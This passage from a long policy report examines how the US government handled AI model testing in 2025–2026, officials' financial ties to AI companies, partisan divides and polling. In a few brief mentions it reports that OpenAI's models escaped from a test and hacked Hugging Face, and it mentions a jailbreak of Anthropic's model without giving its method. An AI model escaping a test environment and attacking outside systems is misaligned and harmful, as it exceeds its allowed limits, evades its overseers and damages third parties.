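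Improvisation explains more of what happened. Ten days before the order, Trump had given several agencies until August to design a voluntary testing scheme, so in June the government had no threshold for calling a model dangerous and no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Officials used a law written for other purposes, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented. Two weeks later, officials handled a similar model completely differently.

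Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) made much the same criticism in a letter on 3 August, calling the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". According to CyberScoop, they argued that the government had overstepped with Anthropic in June and then been too passive in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

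The senators worried mainly that customers who fear losing an American model overnight, through what they called a "black-box" process, may choose a Chinese one instead. They asked for a public statement of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a framework set by statute, according to MeriTalk. The letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) is addressed to three cabinet secretaries, as well as Wiles, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. It is not addressed to anyone from the Center, which suggests the senators thought others were making the decisions.

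It is unclear whether the administration ever replied. MeriTalk noted that the White House had reportedly finished its voluntary framework on time that week but had not said what was in it or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were among the companies to be tested, had already seen a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to Politico's reporting in Fortune (2026).

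On this evidence, the government acted in both cases because it was concerned about hacking, and its responses differed so much because it had no settled procedure. Politics may have made the order against Anthropic more severe. The Center's evaluations apparently contributed little to that order. They may have helped to end both restrictions, but no published result shows what the Center found or whether a bad result would have extended the restrictions.

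### Which records would settle it?

The most useful document would show whether anyone in the government tried Amazon's technique on models from Anthropic's competitors before Lutnick signed the letter. If testers found that Fable gave an attacker much more help than those models, the order was a response to risk. If they found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the same help and officials still acted against Anthropic alone, politics would be hard to rule out. If no one ran the comparison, officials improvised the order without testing whether Fable was more dangerous than its competitors.

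The letter's drafting history would also help. The National Security Agency was reportedly asking for controls before Fable's release, so a draft may predate Jassy's call. If one does, the jailbreak triggered the order but the real reason was older, perhaps the dispute over foreign access to Mythos.

The Center's reports on Fable and GPT-5.6, with their dates and recipients, would show whether its findings reached the decision-makers in time. For GPT-5.6, they would also show whether the testers found anything between 26 June and 7 July that justified the wait or ending it. The department could release much of this without helping an attacker. Just Security suggested in June that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps a company must take to remove it, and whether other models are likely to have the same weakness.

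## What ties link officials and AI companies, and what influence can be traced to them?

Many officials who shape AI policy in Washington have invested in technology companies or worked for them, and several people who shaped it under Biden have since gone to Anthropic. These ties show only that influence was possible, though critics in each camp treat the other camp's ties as proof of improper influence. To show that influence occurred, an investigator would need to establish that the official had something to gain or lose and had an opportunity to act on that interest. They would also need to find a decision that came out differently because of the tie and rule out other plausible reasons for it.

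Ties to AI companies are too common to prove much about influence by themselves. ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* reports that 380 of Trump's political appointees or their spouses have financial connections to the chipmaker Nvidia. More than 320 have ties to Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind has agreed to let the Center test its models. Someone with a stake has therefore probably taken part in most federal decisions about AI, whether or not that stake affected the outcome.

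### David Sacks's investments and waivers

David Sacks has drawn more criticism for his investments than any other official working on AI. Before the 2024 election, Sacks, a venture capitalist, hosted what SFist (2025) calls a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco mansion. Trump then made him the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep private work but serve only 130 days a year, and he remained a general partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

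In September 2025, Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks whether he had passed the limit on his working days, noting that the administration was on its 167th business day (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The White House had said it counted only the days on which Sacks worked as its adviser, and Craft had said he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. Government guidance counts any day with more than trivial work, so a morning of official emails in California might count as a day. The White House has not published a list of his working days, so outsiders cannot tell whether he exceeded the limit.

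The criminal conflict-of-interest law would normally have barred Sacks from working on policies that affected his investments, so the White House gave him ethics waivers. The first, dated 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever. A later one covered AI. "General applicability" refers to rules for a whole industry, so on this wording Sacks could help write crypto policy but could not handle a deal with a company he partly owned. If the AI waiver had the same limit, he could advise on what the Center should test in general, but not on its evaluation of a model from a company he had invested in.

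Biden's officials used waivers too. A list from the Biden White House (2023) includes one for Andrew Slavitt, a temporary adviser on COVID-19. It let him work on matters that might affect several companies, but not on matters to which those companies were a party. Sacks's waiver had much the same formal limit but differed in scale, covering policy for an entire industry rather than the response to one emergency.

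In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* repeated the figure and called on him to resign. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". His sales included his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers, but the approval is less reassuring because Trump had fired that office's director a month before the first waiver.

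Sacks may well have lost money by selling some stakes and still have stood to gain from the ones he kept. But the count of 449 doesn't show which policies would benefit him. Replit, one of Craft's investments, sells a coding tool that runs on other companies' models. It would gain from cheap and plentiful models, and could lose if the government took one of its suppliers offline.

Sacks had influence over AI policy. He co-wrote the AI Action Plan, and he urged senators to drop a new restriction on chip exports, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). The White House shelved his first few proposals for an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but Trump signed one in December 2025. That is good evidence that Sacks helped to change a decision, but not that his investments were the reason. OpenAI, Google and the venture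 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the same measure for months, and Sacks's arguments for it sounded sincere. Even Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who lobbied against Sacks's policies, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was with Sacks's judgment rather than his conflicts of interest.

Sacks left the post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science advisers. Industry executives and venture capitalists with large AI investments hold 12 of the council's 13 seats, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by an advocacy group. The council writes reports and recommendations and has no authority over the Center.

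### Emil Michael, xAI and the blacklisting of Anthropic

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and now one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, owned part of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while he was negotiating with its competitor Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* gives the dates from his financial filings:

- **March 2025:** Michael disclosed a stake worth between $500,000 and $1 million.
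- **18 December 2025:** The Office of Government Ethics issued him a certificate for selling it.
- **22 December 2025:** The Pentagon announced an agreement to use xAI's models on its internal AI platform.
- **9 January 2026:** He sold the stake for between $5 million and $25 million.

These ranges allow a gain as small as $4 million, and the article's headline figure of $24 million is close to the largest they allow. Richard Painter, who was chief ethics lawyer to President George W. Bush, said no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official hold AI stock while working on AI matters. The Pentagon said Michael had complied with every ethics rule but did not answer detailed questions, so it is unclear whether he took part in the December agreement. The Pentagon had also picked xAI's Grok for an earlier project in July 2025, but Michael has said he took over the department's AI work only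 in August.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was the decision that most hurt a competitor of xAI. Michael had a financial interest in autumn 2025, when he owned xAI stock while scrutinising Anthropic's contracts, and he could influence the outcome because he led the talks. But he sold the stock about two months before the Pentagon formally made the designation in March 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trump were also openly hostile to Anthropic, and neither needed Michael to persuade him.

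Michael's own explanation is that Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons got in the way of military plans. In WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), he gives the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a person to identify the target. He told the hosts of a podcast that he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle". (Sacks is one of the podcast's hosts but was absent that day.)

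The courts have since examined the Pentagon's reasons. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the Pentagon made two separate designations of Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that one violated the First Amendment, because officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. In September an appeals court upheld the other 2–1, finding "ample support" for the view that Anthropic's restrictions posed a security risk. Lin's ruling is evidence of a political motive and the appeals court's of a military one, but neither is evidence of a link to xAI.

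Michael again called Anthropic a supply chain risk on television on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading and more than ten months after he sold his stock in a competitor. His view evidently did not depend on owning that stock. The stake was a serious conflict of interest, and he should have sold it sooner, but the evidence does not show that it caused the designation. The best check would be records of how he handled xAI's terms in autumn 2025. If he demanded the same freedom of use from xAI as from Anthropic, the financial explanation would be even weaker.

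### Howard Lutnick, Nvidia and Megaspeed

Lutnick's finances matter more directly to the Center because he is at the top of its chain of command. Before joining the cabinet, he ran Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm that controls Newmark, a property broker for data centres. He promised to give up his stake in Cantor by 19 May 2025 but did not finish doing so until 6 October, according to Warren and Dean (2025). They asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate. The White House had given him a waiver in a memorandum dated 8 July, seven weeks after the deadline.

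Much of Lutnick's stake went to his sons Brandon and Kyle, who now lead the firm. Under the Office of Government Ethics' standard ethics agreement, an official must treat the interests of a spouse or minor child as his own, but not those of an adult child. The transfer therefore removed most of Lutnick's conflict of interest under the criminal law while keeping the money in the family. The impartiality rule, which carries no criminal penalty, could still apply to matters involving his sons' firm.

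The best-documented decision in which to look for influence concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that officials suspected of passing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and could have put it on the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the companies it names. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had supported blacklisting Megaspeed but Commerce had not, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Commerce listed the company on 23 November, after a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed.

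Three House Democrats suspected that Lutnick had delayed to protect Cantor's investment in Nvidia. The firm held a position of about $1.2 billion in the chipmaker when he took office, according to UA.News' *US Democrats request documents from Cantor Fitzgerald over Nvidia*, which summarises CNBC's reporting. The volume of Cantor's declared Nvidia positions fell by almost half between September 2025 and March 2026. CNBC also noted that there was no known evidence that Lutnick's sons had inside information.

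Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Export Decision Reportedly Draws Democrats’ Question* quotes Cantor's response that it held the shares mainly because of equity swaps. In such a swap, a client receives any gain on a share and bears any loss without owning it, and the firm buys the share as a hedge, to cover any gain it must pay the client. Cantor said its position shrank because it was unwinding these hedges. If this is right, the family had far less to lose than the $1.2 billion figure suggests. The Democrats have asked for the firm's trading records, which could confirm Cantor's account.

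Lutnick had the opportunity, and Bessent's account suggests that the decision would have gone the other way without the Commerce Department. But the department may have held back for other reasons. Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it" because of the risk of "a blowup with China". Commerce and the Justice Department said that Justice had taken the lead on the case in 2025, and officials often avoid public action during a criminal investigation. Nvidia may also have had some effect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents handed the case over after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

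The administration had also agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, so leniency toward Nvidia's customers fit its general policy. Financial influence therefore remains unproven, though the case for it is stronger than the case against Michael because other agencies wanted a different outcome. Knowing whether Commerce was equally slow to blacklist companies with no connection to Nvidia would help.

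Neither decision involved the Center's tests, and no public evidence links any test or report to the Lutnick family's investments. The family would benefit from rapid AI growth generally through its data-centre business, but in June 2026 Lutnick signed the order that took Anthropic's newest models offline.

### Former employers

A former job creates a different kind of tie. The official may have nothing left to gain from the old employer but may still share its outlook and know whom to call there.

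| Official | Earlier employer | Government role |
|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI adviser; planned to leave in June 2026 |
| Scott Kupor | Andreessen Horowitz | Head of the federal personnel office; a leader of the Super Intelligence Force |
| Michael Kratsios | Thiel Capital, then Scale AI | White House science and technology director |
| Michael LoSapio | Palantir | Nominee to lead the cybersecurity agency CISA |

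Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, xAI and many smaller companies, and it wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. Krishnan worked to advance that policy at the White House. Kupor's office helps set federal hiring rules, so he could ease the Center's recruiting difficulties or ignore them. There is no public evidence that he has done either.

Kratsios was once chief of staff at Thiel Capital, Peter Thiel's investment firm (Fortune, 2024), and later worked at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and also tests models. In February 2025 Scale announced that it would be the first outside evaluator to work with the Center. The timing looks suspicious because Trump had already picked Kratsios for his White House job, but the Senate had not yet confirmed him. The institute had also existed for more than a year under Biden, so talks with Scale could easily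 have begun before Kratsios had any say. In July 2026 he told Congress that the Center would benefit from more resources, which an official trying to spare his old industry from testing would be unlikely to do.

LoSapio's nomination has raised more objections. Trump chose him on 9 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*. Since 2024 he had been chief information security officer at Palantir, a data analytics company with large contracts across the government. CISA is one of the three agencies behind the voluntary testing scheme, although Cybersecurity Dive's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reports that the White House seems to be sidelining it in a key AI security initiative.

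Maggie Hassan, who is in line to chair the Senate committee reviewing LoSapio's nomination as CISA director, questioned his independence because Palantir's tools had helped the immigration agency ICE. A cybersecurity executive who had worked with LoSapio called him an "exceptional choice" and pointed out that he defends one of the most heavily targeted organisations in the world. Both views appear in CyberScoop's *CISA director pick already drawing concern from Hill Dems over Palantir connection*. Under the ordinary one-year rule, he would have to stand aside from matters in which Palantir was a party but could still work on tests of other companies' models.

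At his nomination hearing, LoSapio said he did not regard the riot at the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an "attack", and Senator Richard Blumenthal said this lack of independence from the White House disqualified him, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*. Selling shares and standing aside from Palantir's contracts would not address this concern about his political independence. Republican senator Thom Tillis reportedly planned to block the nomination, so LoSapio may never take office.

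### Elon Musk and Stephen Miller

Musk spent heavily to elect Trump, and as a special government employee he led the cost-cutting team DOGE while owning the AI company xAI. In April 2025 House Democrats asked the Commerce Department how it would stop him from using the department to enrich himself, according to The New Republic's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Elon Musk’s Lucrative Conflicts of Interest*. Their examples were about satellites and broadband, including a change to a rural internet programme that might raise his company Starlink's share from about $4 billion to between $10 billion and $20 billion.

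The Center's probationary staff were threatened with firing in February 2025, and Musk might have gained from having no government tester for xAI's models. But the same cuts threatened new employees throughout the government, and xAI later agreed to let the Center test its models. Musk had also supported a 2024 California bill that would have required frontier developers to take safety measures, so it isn't obvious that he wanted the testers gone.

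A smaller stake in xAI may matter more now. Stephen Miller, Trump's chief of staff since November, reported in his financial disclosures that his wife, Katie, owned between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI stock. Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months* reports that she bought it in December 2025, after becoming a consultant to the company. She then posted more than 400 times about OpenAI, its products or its chief executive, almost always negatively. She denied that money had influenced her.

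Miller must stay out of particular matters that would directly affect the stock's value, unless the couple has sold it or he has an exemption or waiver. This could restrict him considerably, because the Super Intelligence Force reports to him and deals with both xAI and its competitors.

Other officials have promised to recuse themselves. Jacob Helberg, a former Palantir adviser who became an under secretary of state, kept stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX but promised to stay out of matters that could affect them, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025). Recusal is stricter than a waiver, provided someone checks that he complies.

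### Anthropic's own ties

Anthropic also has political ties, and Sacks complained about them long before the company's models were blocked. Biden officials who joined the company include Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy for Biden's National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company.

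A regulator who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it while still in office. Kelly had the opportunity to do so, but the institute's report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed the model's weakness to jailbreaks and was not visibly gentler than the report on OpenAI's o1, so it does not look like a favour to Anthropic. No one has shown that she discussed a job with Anthropic before she left.

Anthropic has recruited Republicans too. On 13 February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). The company was also paying lobbying firms with connections to each party. Two weeks after the appointment, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, the government's harshest public action against an American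 AI company up to that point. Liddell may have helped in private, but his appointment did not prevent the order. Collin Burns reportedly lost the Center's directorship because he had worked at Anthropic.

Critics of Anthropic also point to money from the effective altruism movement, whose concern about AI had worried some NIST staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics feared that he and his allies were using the fellows to steer Congress toward rules about remote catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination.

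The fellowships gave people sympathetic to the donors' views a chance to influence policy, and it is fair to want that disclosed. But the members of Congress who took on fellows could ignore their advice, and many had other reasons to worry about AI. To show that the fellowships influenced policy, critics would need to find a clause or vote that a fellow changed. Donors who believe that AI could kill everyone would fund such fellowships whether or not they owned shares in Anthropic, so the investment explains less than it might seem to.

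In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director with concerns about the institute's plan to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that NIST had given no public notice of the awards, asked how it would choose recipients on merit, and argued that much of the field's research was self-referential and had not faced proper review. Politico reported that the expected recipient was the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The lawmakers identified a procedural weakness before any harm was public. An open competition with independent reviewers would have addressed most of their complaint, regardless of who won.

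### The "regulatory capture" charge and OpenAI's request

Sacks made his charge of regulatory capture in reply to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of unpredictable AI systems. Sacks also blamed the company for state rules that he thought were damaging start-ups. Like Vance, he suspected that established companies welcome rules that would put a smaller competitor out of business, because they can afford the lawyers and safety teams. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company agreed with the administration on most AI policy and proposed alternatives where it disagreed.

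The theory that large companies support regulation to hold back smaller competitors is reasonable, and economists have documented the pattern in other industries, but it is harder to apply to the rules Anthropic has supported. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that the company endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would have asked for the heaviest duties to fall on smaller developers. Anthropic could still benefit if strict rules made customers trust large developers more, or if its own safety methods became the standard that other developers had to follow. The government's treatment of the company in 2026 gives little sign that Anthropic had captured federal officials.

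OpenAI's request for a better-funded Center suggests that the industry doesn't simply want weak testing. Some officials who had come from investing were warier of oversight. Sacks wanted a light national framework, and Axios describes Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as carrying on Sacks and Krishnan's agenda inside the White House. They objected to heavy regulation more than to the Center itself, since the Action Plan Sacks helped write gave the Center much of its current work.

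The difference may come from the kinds of business involved. A venture investor usually owns parts of many young companies, which a delay or a compliance bill can put out of business. OpenAI can afford to prepare a model for testing and gains from knowing in advance whom it has to satisfy, especially after its experience with GPT-5.6. In its March 2025 proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI suggested that companies working voluntarily with a reshaped institute get relief from state AI laws. On those terms, a stronger Center would make state laws less of a burden for OpenAI.

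That makes OpenAI's request self-interested, but it could still improve testing, because more staff would let the Center run longer and harder tests on all companies' models, including OpenAI's. The request would be better evidence that OpenAI is open to scrutiny if the company also supported a legal duty to provide its models, or gave up any right to delay the results.

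## Is the dispute between the parties or within them?

Republicans have run the executive branch since January 2025, so almost everyone who has given the Center orders since then works for a Republican president. Their influence would look partisan even if party loyalty did not motivate it. If the dispute is between the parties, other Republicans should want what the White House wants from AI testing, and Democrats should want something else.

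### Where the parties differ

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, he wrote on social media that fears about AI were a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

Democrats have promised much more oversight, and the November midterms gave them the majorities to pursue it. According to Lau and colleagues, they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. After taking control in January 2027, they plan to investigate chip exports, how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Senator Ed Markey joked on election day about how many subpoenas his colleagues would issue.

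The election has also strained at least one bipartisan partnership. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had written the FRONTIER Act together. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, and would require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan needs his support less in a Democratic House.

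### Republicans who want more oversight

The day after Trump's "hoax" post, ten members of the House wrote to their leaders asking them to "immediately take up" legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the effort, and the Republicans who signed were Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The ten pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face. They concluded that the country could not rely on companies' "risky testing protocols" or on the incidents companies chose to report. This is an argument for outside testing, but three signatures from a party with more than 200 House members show only modest dissent. Speaker Mike Johnson then cancelled a day of votes, and the House left for a recess that lasted through the election.

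A week earlier, Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and wider allegations about AI's risks. He was plainly not following the White House's lead, since OpenAI was on good terms with Trump.

In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Democrats Beyer and George Whitesides and Republican Nathaniel Moran. More than two dozen members have joined. They intend to help write bills and to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus is a voluntary group that cannot summon witnesses, so for now its formation shows only that members of both parties are interested in the issue.

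Outside Congress, the administration's most stubborn opponents on AI have included Republican governors. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of them opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in Trump's 2025 tax bill, and that the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes later clashes with Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and with Republicans in Utah, whose AI safety bill the administration "categorically" opposed. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that most Republican voters did not agree that having no regulation was best.

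The administration has had the same argument internally. In the dispute over Anthropic's models, the National Security Agency reportedly pressed for controls and an economic adviser for terms friendlier to industry. But the officials most worried about security are not always the Center's allies. Sean Cairncross, whose office asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, also reportedly told the Center to stop publishing.

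Democrats are also divided, though so far mostly over who gets to oversee AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work away from them.

### What voters want from government testing

Voters are less divided on testing than politicians are. The most relevant polls are the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) and *AI Toplines* (2026), which asked about the Center itself, and the University of Maryland Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The figures are percentages in favour.

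| Pollster and date | Sample | Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 respondents | Authorise the AI Safety Institute through legislation | 63 | 48 |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults | Make AI that takes important decisions about people pass a government test before use | 81 | 84 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "Government safety testing on AI models" | 56 | 65 |
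| Same survey | Same | Required rather than voluntary government review before release | 70 | 62 |
| Same survey | Same | Require companies to run safety tests before release | 72 | 72 |
| Same survey | Same | Authorise the Center through legislation | 67 | 66 |

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the gap between the parties in support for establishing the Center in law fell from 15 points to one, because Republican support rose by 18 points. But the wording of the question also changed. The first version was about an "AI Safety Institute" that would reduce harm to national security, public safety and "individual rights". The second described an office that tests American and foreign systems for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and included a warning that a future administration could weaken it. Republicans may have changed their minds about the Center, preferred the new description,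 or been influenced by the fact that the Center was part of a Republican government by 2026.

Answers to the other questions in the June survey suggest a similar effect. Republicans were more favourable when the question described testing that the federal government was already doing for national security. Democrats were more favourable when the choice was between compulsory and voluntary review. Each party's figures come from about 350 people, so a gap under about ten points could be chance. But the pattern makes sense if Democrats want AI companies tested and distrust the people now in charge of the testing.

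There is better evidence that trust depends on who is president. Fox News' *Regulate AI?* found that in April 2023, under Biden, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had at least some confidence that the government could properly regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) instead reports the share with little or no confidence, which was 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats in 2024, and 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats by February 2026.

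In the Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans favoured a government test that would look for biased decisions, after reading a briefing and arguments from both sides. This suggests that Republican voters don't generally see tests for bias as a left-wing project, although some may have been supporting the test's other parts, which would look for security flaws and breaches of regulations. Still, NIST had removed fairness from its agreement with outside partners five months earlier.

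Some of these pollsters have a stake in the answer. In Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, the AI Policy Institute's director called the measures in the institute's 2025 poll "core policy asks." The institute also recruited its 2026 sample from people who sign up for online surveys. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) polled 750 Republican voters and found that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, while 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies. But Gallup got similar results in 2025 from a nationally representative sample, in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

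### Has the gap widened?

The partisan gap on regulation doesn't seem to have widened, at least during 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same question to about 1,300 adults twice, and most of them took part both times. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. By June and July the figures were 80% and 58%, so the gap had shrunk by two points, too small a change to mean anything.

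Republicans and Democrats have diverged in their general feelings about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 survey, 53% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. When the institute asked almost the same question in June 2026, the figures were 52% for Republicans and 61% for Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that Democrats' opinions of them have since worsened while Republicans' have improved.

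Opinion splits most sharply when pollsters mention politicians. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight issues tested. Many voters also don't yet favor either party on AI. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the subject.

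### The AI super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate its spending with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. One, Leading the Future, wants a single national framework with light rules instead of separate state laws. It raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

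Its main opponent, Public First, supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the group's super PAC had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

Both networks backed candidates from both parties. Leading the Future has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and although several of its main donors are prominent Trump supporters, its three biggest beneficiaries in the early primaries were Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Its strategy was to run advertisements about subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if they didn't mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

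The most expensive fight between the networks took place within one party, in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost in June. The victory cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

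Over the whole election, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it chose many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Those who lost included Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in heavily Republican South Carolina, on whom the network spent more than $4.1 million.

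The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules. It also supported Obernolte's primary campaign, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). In September Obernolte signed the letter on AI oversight along with Valerie Foushee, a Democrat and one of Public First's top beneficiaries.

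The networks disagreed mainly about whether federal law should override state law, which affects the Center only indirectly. The election result is also a poor guide to what voters want from testing. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their choice, and most Republicans opposed having a new one nearby but voted Republican anyway. Voters can also oppose data centres over electricity bills without having an opinion about bioweapons tests.

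### What a new majority could change

"Partisan" is therefore a poor description of most of the pressure on the Center since 2025. NIST's removal of words in March 2025 reflected a party's beliefs, but the later disputes over releases and publication were mostly between Republicans, and the president could settle them. Influence from factions is harder to predict. Replacing an official changes little when a party agrees on what it wants from an agency, but if its factions disagree, policy can reverse as soon as different people have the president's attention. Without an intervening election, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went from blocking Anthropic's models in June to vouching for the company in September.

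A new majority in Congress does not end presidential influence either. Trump's appointees will still run the Commerce Department in January. Democrats will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and write the first draft of the Center's budget, but they will be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Any new law on testing will need support from Republicans like Obernolte and Hawley.

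Democrats could still politicise testing by putting pressure on the testers. A committee chair might threaten the Center's budget unless it tests for a favoured risk, or demand a report that embarrasses the president before the staff have finished it. Public First's ten winners are also indebted to a network that gets much of its money from Anthropic, whose models the Center tests, and they deserve the same scrutiny as officials with shares in Nvidia. Subpoenaing a finished report that the White House has withheld would be ordinary oversight, but subpoenaing the testers' drafts and private messages could make them more cautious about what they write down.

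## What do critics fear for independent testing, and what do defenders of White House direction answer?

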